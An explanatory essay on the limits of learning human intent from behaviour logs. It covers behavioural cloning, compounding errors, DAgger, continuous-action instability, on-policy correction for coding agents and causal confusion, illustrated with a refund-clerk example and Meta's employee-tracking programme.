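# The limits of learning human intent from logs of human behaviour

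## What does a log of behaviour contain?

In learning from demonstrations, developers record people doing a task and train an AI system on the records, so that nobody has to write out the rules of the task or define what counts as doing it well. The records may hold steering movements, mouse clicks, edits to a document or decisions about customers. People produce them in the ordinary course of work, which makes them cheap and plentiful. How far developers can infer what people were trying to do depends a good deal on what the records contain.

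In April 2026, Meta began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on the computers of its employees in the United States, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. A staff research scientist wrote in an internal memo that Meta's models were poor at copying the way people operate a computer, for instance when choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson told Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". Meta's larger aim was to build agents, which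 are AI systems that carry out work on a computer by themselves.

Collection lasted about two months. Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that Meta announced a pause on 22 June because anyone at the company could read the data. A Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline quotes a spokesperson who had "no indication" of improper access and would not say how long the pause would last. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the programme was still suspended in mid-September, and that Meta indicated participation would be optional if it resumed. Employees had objected that the tracking could capture passwords and immigration documents, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition to scrap it. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no newer status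 by late October and conflicting published accounts of whether the data ever trained a model. The case is therefore good evidence of what a large developer wants to record, but it provides no evidence of how well the resulting models would work.

The tool recorded what Meta's employees did, as clicks and keystrokes, and some of what they saw, as snapshots of their screens. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) says the snapshots were there to provide context. That context was probably thin, since the software took snapshots only now and then, and many clicks would have had no matching picture of the screen. A log, then, is a record of what a person saw and did, with no account of why unless somebody wrote one down. The person is called the demonstrator, and the AI system that trains on the log is called the learner. In some experiments,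 the demonstrator is a stronger AI model instead of a person.

### The refund clerk

A much smaller job makes the structure easier to see. A clerk at an online shop handles requests for refunds. For each request a screen shows the item, its price and its delivery date, and the clerk clicks one of three buttons: approve, refuse or escalate, which passes the request to a manager. Write $o$ for the observation (what the screen showed) and $a$ for the action (which button the clerk clicked). A log of $n$ requests is then a list of pairs:

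$$D = \{(o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), \dots, (o_n, a_n)\}$$

One pair might be a kettle, £35, delivered twelve days earlier, and "approve". A good deal about that decision is missing from the pair:

- The reason for it. The clerk may have approved because the request fell inside a 30-day window, because a cheap kettle is not worth an argument, or because this model has a known fault. Each of these produces exactly the same entry.
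- Anything the clerk took in away from the screen, such as the customer's tone on the phone or a remark the manager made that morning.
- How close the decision was. A click after two seconds and a click after five minutes of doubt look alike unless the log keeps the time.
- Whether the click was right. Slips of the mouse and hasty Friday-evening refusals sit in the log next to considered judgements, with nothing to mark them out.
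- What the clerk would have done with requests that never came in.
- What happened next: whether the kettle really was faulty, or whether the manager later reversed the decision.

Developers can add outcomes to the record, and in robotics they often need to. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) call for records that include observations, commands and observed outcomes. But an outcome may not identify its own cause. In their example, a robot closes its gripper on a cup and fails to secure it. The log now contains a missed grasp, but the robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that cup, or the movement may have come too late. Telling these apart takes evidence from the parts of the system involved. Similarly, if the clerk's log shows that a customer complained after a refusal, the decision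 could have been wrong, or it could have been correct and the customer disliked it.

Whole entries can also be missing, and seldom at random. In June Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes for sensitive tasks, and DIGIT reports that some remote workers with bandwidth problems could ask for an exemption. If employees used the pauses as Meta intended, the log would hold few examples of people dealing carefully with tax papers or medical details, though such examples would be especially useful for training an agent. A refund log that covers online requests but omits the awkward ones that customers settle by phone would have a similar gap.

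Recording more would fix some of this. A shop could log the phone calls, the time each decision took and the manager's reversals. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested something similar in a memo that Reuters saw, writing that agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Records of interventions are valuable because they show where a person disagreed with the machine. But each one is still an observation and an action. It shows that somebody stepped in and what they did, but anyone using the log has to guess the reason unless the person typed one.

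The missing reasons matter because the learner is supposed to learn intent, which here means what a person is trying to bring about and the reasons and limits that guide how they do it. The clerk is trying to refund honest customers without paying out on false claims, while following the shop's rules and not approving sums that only a manager may approve. The log records none of this, so a learner must infer it from the pairs or get it from another source.

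### Copying the clicks and inferring the goal

The two main ways to learn from the pairs both produce a policy, a rule that determines which action to take, or the probability of taking each action, given what the system has observed. We write $\pi(a \mid o)$ for the probability that a policy gives to action $a$ after observation $o$.

Behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's recorded actions from the recorded observations. In its usual form the training procedure adjusts the policy so as to make this sum as large as possible:

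$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

The sum rises when the policy gives high probability to the button the clerk clicked. Suppose the same screen came up 100 times, and the clerk approved 90 times, refused 6 times and escalated 4 times. The policy that scores best on those entries gives these actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. These probabilities summarise the log correctly, but acting on them is an odd way to handle refunds. The system would refuse an average of six customers in every hundred at random, whereas the clerk may have had six good reasons that never reached the screen. A system that always takes the most likely action avoids this randomness, but it approves all 100 requests, including any that the clerk was right to refuse.

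The idea predates its name. Stanford's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists a 1964 paper, "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems", by Widrow, an electrical engineer, and F. W. Smith. Widrow used the Adaline, an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and gives one of two outputs depending on whether the total passes a threshold. He explained that it could be used for control by representing the state of the controlled system as a pattern. Learning which control decision to make then becomes learning to classify patterns, so a machine that can sort pictures into two groups can, in principle, also choose whether to push a cart left or right.

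A later pole balancer by Tolat and Widrow shows the full method, and it already learned from a log in the modern sense. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College describe the set-up. The task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. Each observation was a pair of 5 by 11 pixel images of the pole, taken 100 milliseconds apart, presumably because a single image cannot show which way the pole is falling. For each pair, a teacher supplied the force to apply to the cart. A single Adaline with 110 weights, one for each pixel in the pair, and a threshold was enough to balance the pole. It trained on 4,225 image pairs, and its error was 3.4% after 1,000 training cycles. Tolat and Widrow used no equations of motion. They recorded only the direction of the teacher's force, not its strength, so the log lost part of the demonstration before training began. The loss did no harm in this task, because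 pushing fully one way or the other is enough to keep a pole up.

In 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that turned camera images of the road into steering directions. He later trained versions of it on a few minutes of a person's driving. The phrase "behavioural cloning" for this kind of training became common in the 1990s, when researchers were also training programs on logs of people using a flight simulator.

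Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same pairs to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action or outcome according to how good it is for someone. The learner searches for a reward function under which the recorded clicks are sensible choices, then picks its own actions to score well on it. The hope is that the inferred goal will still apply in situations where copying clicks does not work. Suppose the shop adds a fourth button that offers a voucher. Cloning has nothing to copy, because the log contains no click on that button. A reward function that puts numbers on the customer's satisfaction and the shop's costs can immediately rank the voucher against the other three options, provided the numbers are right.

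Economists had worked with a version of this inference for decades. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on observed choices, without appeal to any inner measure of satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another is affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first, and a consistent shopper will not buy the second when both are affordable. The approach became known as "revealed preference", and critics have long disputed inferring what people want from what they choose.

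### Four things that "learning the job" can mean

A developer who says that a system has learned the clerk's job could mean that it predicts the clerk's clicks on requests like those in the log, or that it acts well in situations the log does not cover. The developer could also mean that the system acts for the clerk's reasons, or that it does what people want even where the clerk gets things wrong. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

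Prediction is easy to measure. The developer holds back 1,000 entries from training and counts how often the policy picks the same button as the clerk. If it does so 970 times, it predicts the clerk's choices well, but the developer still doesn't know how it will handle a request to refund a £2,000 laptop when the most expensive item in the log cost £150. Cloning maximises a sum with one term for each recorded entry and none for the laptop, so a policy that would escalate the request and one that would approve it can get exactly the same score. Which policy results then depends on something other than the log, such as the network's design or its earlier training. The result may be fine, since a model already trained on a great deal of human writing could well treat a very expensive refund with caution, but that caution would come from the writing. Gao and colleagues make the equivalent point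 about robots, where a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes.

Even a system that copes with many new situations may act for different reasons than the person it learned from. Suppose the clerk approves late returns of small appliances because the manufacturer reimburses the shop, which the screen doesn't show. The trained policy approves them because the item is a small appliance. The two agree on new models, at new prices and throughout the Christmas rush. When the manufacturer ends the arrangement, the clerk stops approving these returns, but the policy keeps approving them because the screen looks the same as before. The end of the arrangement is itself a new situation, and a policy that acted well in every situation would leave little to criticise in its conduct. But nobody can test every situation, and knowing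 the reasons behind a policy's actions is one of the few ways to judge how it will behave in the untested ones.

The clerk's reasons may be poor. If the shop measures how many requests each clerk closes in an hour, and escalations are slow, a clerk under pressure may refuse doubtful claims instead of escalating them. A learner that captured this reason perfectly would refuse doubtful claims too. Neither the shop's owner nor the customers wanted that, and the clerk might not defend it when under less pressure. Doing better than the clerk requires a standard from outside the clerk's conduct, such as the shop's written policy or a manager's review of past decisions. Somebody must also decide whose wishes count when the shop and its customers disagree.

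A system that serves people better can get a lower prediction score. Suppose the clerk makes a mistake on 5 of every 100 requests. A system that handles all 100 correctly matches the clerk on only 95, while a system that also copies the clerk's mistakes matches on all 100. A developer who chooses between them by prediction score will choose the system that makes the mistakes.

Meta's stated purpose was modest by this measure. Operating a dropdown menu takes little more than prediction, because opening one doesn't involve much hidden reasoning and the screen soon shows whether the attempt worked. Bosworth's longer-term plan was for agents that "primarily do the work", and those agents would also have to decide which menu item to choose.

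## Why do copied policies fail in situations the human never met?

When a cloned policy runs, its actions affect what it observes next. The log holds the situations that the demonstrator's actions led to. While the policy copies accurately, it stays in much the same situations and the log remains a good guide. After a mistake, it may face a situation the demonstrator never encountered.

Suppose the shop wants its agent to operate the refund software as well as make the decisions, so that a morning's requests take 100 clicks. Things can go wrong like this:

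1. The agent misclicks and opens the exchange form, which looks a lot like the refund form.
2. The clerk hardly ever opened that form by mistake. The log has almost no entries that begin there, so training has done little to settle what the policy does on that screen.
3. The agent clicks where the confirm button would be on the refund form, and the shop sends the customer a second kettle.
4. The order now shows an open exchange and an unpaid refund. The clerk never saw that combination at all, so another error is likelier still.

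Covariate shift is a difference between the situations in the training log and those the learner meets when it acts. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input to a prediction.) In the example, the policy's own mistakes cause the shift, but a change in the world, such as new refund software, can also cause one. Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion, where a policy relies on the wrong cues, counts as covariate shift.

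The policy's own mistakes do much less harm in the clerk's original three-button job, because a wrong refusal doesn't change the next request in the queue. The harm grows with the number of steps that depend on one another.

### How quickly errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. They consider a task with a horizon of $T$ steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The policy's error rate, $\varepsilon$, is how often it picks a different action from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator met. For instance, a policy that matches the clerk on 970 of 1,000 held-back entries has an error rate of about 3%.

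The argument goes by imagining the policy and the demonstrator starting from the same place, with the same luck. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the error rate at step $t$, so that the rates for all the steps add up to $T\varepsilon$. Until their first disagreement the two are in identical situations, so the chance that they first disagree at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. The chance that they have parted by any given step is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. The log tells us nothing about how the policy behaves after that, so the proof assumes the worst, which is one unit of extra cost at every remaining step. The expected extra cost of each step is then at most $T\varepsilon$, and there are $T$ steps:

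$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} T\varepsilon \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's.

An error rate of 1% over 100 steps gives a feel for the numbers. The chance of getting through with no error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the policy can never undo an error, it spends every step after its first one off course, and the expected number of such steps is

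$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37.$$

If the policy instead loses one step per error and then continues as before, the expected loss is $100 \times 0.01$, or 1 step. So a policy with a prediction score of 99% may lose, on average, a hundredth of the task or more than a third of it.

The bound here is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is every step in the task, so it is useless as a forecast. How the loss grows with the length of the task matters more. With an error rate of 0.1% and no way to recover, the policy loses about 5 steps out of 100 and about 19 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

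*Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Vodrahalli, 2017), gives a contrived game in which this happens. At each step the learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. The right answer is the digit in the picture if the previous right answer was 0, and the other digit if it was 1. The demonstrator never slips, so in the log the previous press always matches the previous right answer. If a learner relies on its own previous press, then after one slip it will be wrong at every step until it slips again, even though it is applying the rule perfectly. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, about 29 of the first 100 presses will be wrong on average.

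Mistakes are easier to correct in most real tasks than in this case. For example, a driver who drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb can steer back. But a good driver seldom drifts, so the log may hold few examples of steering back from there, and a policy copied from it may not recover where the driver would.

### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's situations

The obvious remedy is to find out what the demonstrator would do in the places where the learner ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

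1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and clone a policy from the log.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the log, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and a person labels the situations it reaches with the correct action. The test uses a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the steering, and each lap gave about 1,000 log entries. Training on more of the person's own laps did not improve the copied policy, because the laps were all very similar and none contained the learner's mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost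 never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

The same thing happened in a Super Mario game, where the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned Mario sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle, and more recordings of the planner didn't help. With DAgger, Mario got stuck in the early rounds, the planner supplied the correct buttons, and later policies got free. The best version travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

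The gain was much smaller in a handwriting test, where the policy read words one letter at a time and the only information carried from one step to the next was its guess at the previous letter. Accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. This fits the explanation, since a wrong guess changes little of the policy's next input.

DAgger also has a better bound. Suppose a single wrong action would add at most $u$ to the total cost if the demonstrator took over straight afterwards. Then DAgger eventually finds a policy whose extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now an error rate in the situations that the learners reach. If the demonstrator can always get the kart back on course within three steps, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps leaves the kart off course for at most about 3 steps instead of 37. If a single wrong action can ruin the whole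 run, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. The bound also assumes, as Gao and colleagues point out, that some policy can achieve a low error rate in the situations the learner visits.

A fixed log cannot supply the answers in step 3. The situations that come up depend on the mistakes of a policy that did not exist when recording ended, and another network trained on the same log would make different mistakes. A shop might have ten million entries and still have no record of what the clerk would do about an open exchange with an unpaid refund, so somebody has to ask the clerk. On-policy data is data from the situations that a learner's own actions lead to. Meta's recordings of employees at their ordinary work contained none, but Bosworth's idea of recording when employees step in to correct an agent would produce some.

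People find this kind of correction hard to give. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that when control keeps switching between a person and a policy, the machine may start to oscillate, making it hard for the person to steer sensibly. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to switch. They take over when the machine enters an unsafe state and hand back control once it is safe. This is easier for the person, but the new data covers only the problems they noticed.

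### When more demonstrations are enough

For over a decade, researchers read the quadratic bound as a reason to avoid plain cloning on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the penalty came from the way the earlier analysis measured errors. They analysed training with log loss, which is the usual form of behavioural cloning. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

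$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of recorded runs, $R$ is the most that a whole run can cost and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses among. The horizon does not appear, except through $R$. If each of 100 steps can cost 1, then $R$ is 100. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 14,000 runs bring the guaranteed extra cost down to one step. A task twice as long needs twice as many runs, whereas the older analysis would have called for four times as many.

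This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes the error rate as given, while the newer result concerns how fast errors disappear as the log grows. Suppose again that a policy has a 1% error rate over 100 steps. If its errors fall evenly, 63% of runs contain at least one, and the chance that ten recorded runs would reveal none of them is about 1 in 23,000. Training on even a modest log should therefore rule out this policy and find a better one. If the errors are instead concentrated in 1% of runs, the log may well not reveal them, but the other 99% of runs go perfectly and the average loss is at most one step. Quadratic damage requires errors that are common across runs, and a log of whole runs reveals such errors fastest.

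Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With penalties scaled so that the maximum total was the same for runs of any length, the copy's shortfall did not grow as runs got longer. The demonstrators were trained programs, which are much more consistent than people.

The result depends on several conditions, including that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern networks do. If it has separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth can return, and on-policy correction can help again. The result also depends on the demonstrator being consistent. Judging by the log, the clerk who approves 90 out of 100 identical-looking requests appears to act partly at random. For demonstrators like that, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case, and asking them further questions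 doesn't remove the problem.

The learner's set of policies must also contain the demonstrator's own policy, and this is probably the condition that fails most often. A small model may be unable to represent what a large one does. A policy that sees only the current screen cannot match a clerk who remembers the previous one, and the same is true of any other input missing from the log. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error can then depend on the number of steps again. Even if some available policy is a close match, cloning can pick one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the number of steps. They proved that every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness, including those of on-policy methods like DAgger. A method that avoids it exists in theory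 but requires far too much computation to be practical.

### Steering wheels and other continuous actions

The bounds above count how often the policy's action differs from the human's, so they are useful for discrete actions, such as pressing a button or choosing a word, but not for continuous ones, such as steering. If a driver turns the wheel 3.00 degrees and the policy turns it 3.01, that counts as a mismatch. A policy could do this at every step and have an error rate of 100% even though its driving looks normal.

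The effect of these tiny differences depends on the system. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks in which the copy's error while acting grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$ times its error on the demonstrator's data, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. A deviation growing at this rate would go from a millimetre to 13 centimetres in 100 steps.

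Copying can fail in these tasks even though disturbances die away whether or not the demonstrator is steering, and the demonstrator's policy is smooth and predictable. The learner doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions, and two different systems, each with its own demonstrator, can produce data that the learner cannot tell apart. Each demonstrator's policy is stable on its own system but unstable on the other, so a learner that copies closely enough to do well on the recorded data will amplify its own small errors on one of the two systems. This result applies to every training method that uses only the recorded runs and returns a simple, smooth policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice in the environment.

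Engineers were using some of the remedies before anyone had this explanation. One is action chunking, where the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before taking a new observation. This interrupts the loop in which the policy reacts to its own errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that chunking is enough to solve the problem when the system settles down by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that more complicated policies did better in their simulations. These included diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise.

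Neither trick is guaranteed to work when the system is unstable without constant control, like a pole balanced on a cart. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for such systems, no method can always avoid exponential error growth if it learns only from ordinary expert runs, so the data has to change. Plain cloning works again if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Zhang and colleagues create this spread by adding small random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions in some recordings, so that the log includes how the demonstrator responds to being slightly off course. In one simulated task this did about as well as methods that go back to the demonstrator repeatedly, and in another it was more reliable.

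One round of deliberately disturbed demonstrations can replace many rounds of questions, which weakens the case for DAgger somewhat. But this doesn't help with an ordinary workplace log, because somebody must add the disturbances during recording. The closest substitute in such a log is the worker's own mistakes. A clerk who opens the wrong form once a week and backs out of it leaves a record of how to recover, so a slightly careless clerk could be a more useful demonstrator than a perfect one.

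### Tests on language-model agents

A language-model agent issues a command, reads the result and issues another, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its next input. An early mistake therefore changes the files the agent is working on and also remains in its input. The usual test for programming agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, where the agent must search a codebase and write a patch that passes the project's tests.

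Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, first measured the drift. They recorded 50 runs from each of several models on ten programming problems and converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content. They measured how far the cloned models' histories were from those of the model they had copied. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Random subsets of the copied model's own runs stayed close to one another throughout.

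To fix this, they let the learner start each run and hand over to the demonstrator at a random turn within the first 30. They kept only the runs that passed the tests, and trained the learner only on the demonstrator's part. The larger learner had 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), and its demonstrator was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic. The learner solved 36.0% of the 500 bugs after training on 3,000 full demonstrations. It solved 39.0%, or 15 more bugs, after training on 961 corrected runs and 961 full demonstrations, which is about two thirds as many runs. The gap could partly be luck, but a smaller learner showed the same pattern. When the larger learner also trained on its own part of the corrected runs, its score fell to 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% it started with.

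*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original procedure. At each turn either the learner or the demonstrator was chosen at random to act, with the learner becoming more likely to be chosen as training went on. The demonstrator supplied the label for every turn, whoever acted. The learners had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the demonstrator, a coding model, had 30 billion. After training on software tasks from a separate collection, the learners attempted 466 of the 500 bugs, because the other 34 would not run on the test machines.

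| Test | Before this training | Cloning only | With on-policy correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lauffer and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 31.2% | 36.0% | 39.0% |
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion | 11.2% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| Li and colleagues, 8 billion | 7.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% |

Cloning accounts for most of the improvement in every row except perhaps the first, where the learner had already trained on 2,000 demonstrations. Correction adds between 3 and 6.4 points. Li and colleagues also compared the learner's choices with the demonstrator's in situations the learner had reached. As training data increased, the gap between their choices shrank and then widened with cloning, but stayed small with DAgger. On a sample of 100 bugs, cloning reached 20% and then fell to 19% with more data, while DAgger rose to 26%. With the kart, too, further demonstrations stopped helping past a certain point.

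Correcting the learner when it goes off course leaves most of its failures in place. After DAgger training, the 4-billion-parameter learner submitted a patch in 97.9% of its runs but solved only 27.3% of the bugs, so in about 70% of runs it submitted a wrong patch.

The demonstrators in both studies were AI models, which makes correction look easier than it would be with people. A model can read the whole history of a run in seconds and label any number of turns. With 2,000 runs of 30 turns each, DAgger needs 60,000 labels, and for many of them a person would first have to understand messy, half-finished work. Even models can misunderstand that work. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which covers web agents that a stronger model corrects in writing, lists errors such as blaming the wrong step for a failure or referring fluently to something that never appeared on the page.

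### Learners that stop

A learner might be able to detect when its log doesn't determine what to do, even if it can't get the answer. The log of small refunds doesn't show what to do about the £2,000 laptop, but a computer can check whether policies that fit the log would handle it differently.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) builds a method on this. The learner follows one policy that agrees with every entry in the log, while comparing its choices with those of a small group of other policies that also agree with every entry. It stops at the first situation where any of them would act differently. The method is meant for an environment that responds differently from the one in the log, as when a car trained on dry roads drives on ice. Even unlimited demonstrations from the old environment may then give no information about the new one, so the reassuring results about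 log loss no longer apply.

The learner is guaranteed to stop only rarely in the environment where the log came from, and to do almost as well as the demonstrator in the new environment up to the moment it stops. The group of comparison policies can stay small however long the task is. For consistent demonstrators, both the number of unnecessary stops and the performance gap shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so halving them takes about four times as many runs.

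The method needs some recordings of what the demonstrator saw in the new environment, but not what they did. For an unfamiliar city, dashcam footage would be enough, without a record of the steering. A shop about to switch to new refund software would need screen recordings of a competent person using it. If the new screens have nothing in common with the old ones, the learner has to stop immediately.

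Gao and colleagues describe a rougher version of the same idea in robotics, called ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot asks for help when several trained policies disagree or when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. The person's response becomes new on-policy data, so each request makes the next one a little less likely.

The guarantee is of little use unless stopping is safe, because Goel and colleagues count only the harm that arises before the learner stops. A car can often pull over safely, but an agent that stops after cancelling an order and before refunding the customer leaves somebody else with a problem that the guarantee doesn't cover.

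## How can accurate prediction rest on the wrong causes?

A policy trained on a log can rely on the wrong cue even when the log contains the true reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks trained on the same driving recordings. Network A's images include the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In Network B's images, the dashboard is covered. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only B can drive. Network A has learned to brake when the light is on, but when it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to start braking.

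An example with invented numbers shows how high A's score could be. Suppose the log has 6,000 frames, ten per second, and includes 20 stops, with the driver braking for 30 frames in each. The light lags one frame behind the pedal. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on would never brake on the road, but in the log it gets only the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it wrong. That makes 40 errors in 6,000 frames, or a prediction score of 99.3%.

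Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action in the log but did not cause it. For example, suppose each request at the refund desk takes six clicks. The clerk chooses the outcome with the first click, the software copies that choice into a status field, and the clerk carries it out with the other five. A policy can get those five right by reading the field. The field is blank on the first click, so the policy picks approval, the most common outcome, and is right 90% of the time. It matches about 98% of the clerk's clicks even though it approves every request.

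### Observing a light and switching it on

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the driving example, one arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's braking, and another runs from the braking to the light, which comes on a moment later. No arrow runs from the light to the braking. The light still predicts whether the driver will be braking next, because a driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago usually still has a pedestrian in front of the car and so keeps braking.

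Causal reasoning separates observing a variable from setting it. In the invented log the light is on in 600 frames, and the driver is braking in 580 of those. If an engineer rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would brake no more often than usual, which is 600 frames in 6,000. Writing $do(\cdot)$ for setting a variable from outside:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) \approx 0.97, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10$$

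Network A has learned the first number, but it needs the second once it drives, because its own actions then control the light. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model must have the right causal graph if it correctly predicts how the demonstrator would respond to every such setting.

The usual check on a cloned policy, testing it on entries held back from training, doesn't reveal this problem. The held-back frames show the same driver in the same car, with the same light wired to the same pedal, so A scores about 99.3% on them too. A developer who already suspected the light could look at the first frame of each stop, where A is always wrong. But some misleading cues can't be caught this way, because they appear in the log exactly when the true cause does.

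Statistical tests also fail to identify the causes of behaviour from a log. De Haan and colleagues tried one on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. They added the previous action to the inputs as a decoy. The test measures how much information each input adds about the next action once the previous moment is known. The two real causes, position and speed, scored 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the decoy scored 0.027. All three scores are close to zero, so the test would have ruled out every input as a cause of the demonstrator's actions. It fails because the car's motion follows fixed rules, so the previous position, speed and action already determine the current position and speed, which therefore add almost no information.

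### The first experiments

The brake light was only an illustration, so de Haan and colleagues built tasks with the same structure from MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. Trained programs provided the demonstrations. Each task had two versions, and the learner could see the previous action in only one of them. In the Atari games, that action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

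All the policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. As the log grew, the policies without the extra input approached the demonstrator's performance, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the policy that didn't see it, but played worse.

They also reproduced a result from Wang and colleagues, who had trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks had the same architecture, except that only one received the car's own recent path as input.

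| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower means better prediction) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 around the figure of 6.49, so they are weak evidence on their own. But the network with the better prediction score did worse on all three driving measures.

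### Policies that repeat themselves

A car's recent path shows what the driver has just been doing, and drivers mostly keep doing it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known failure that results, the inertia problem, in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In a log with long waits at red lights, a speed of zero predicts very well that the driver isn't pressing the accelerator, so a policy trained on that log may stop at a light and never start again.

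The copycat problem arises when a policy infers the previous action from several past frames and repeats it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and then pulls away. A copycat policy is right on every frame except the one where the light turns green.

To test whether real clones are copycats, the researchers trained a separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. A copycat's actions should be easier to predict than the demonstrator's, and the clones' actions were easier to predict in all six simulated robots tested. The prediction error for the clone was about a third of the demonstrator's in a running robot called HalfCheetah, and about a fortieth in a humanoid. The more predictable clones also tended to perform worse, and some HalfCheetah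 clones never started moving.

Wen and colleagues' remedy uses only the log. While the policy trains, a second network is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of the frames, and the policy is trained to make this fail. Because the previous action really does resemble the next one, deleting all trace of it would also remove information useful for predicting the next. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so training doesn't push the policy to remove what the two actions have in common. This improved performance on a range of tasks, but the developers had to know beforehand that the previous action was the misleading input.

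### A dispute about the diagnosis

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that all of this comes from covariate shift, which the learner's own actions make worse, and not from a causal problem. De Haan and colleagues had called the previous moment a confounder, a factor that influences two others and makes them look related. But the log records the previous moment, and the learner can see both the road and the light. If the log held plenty of frames with every combination of the two, cloning would learn the driver's policy.

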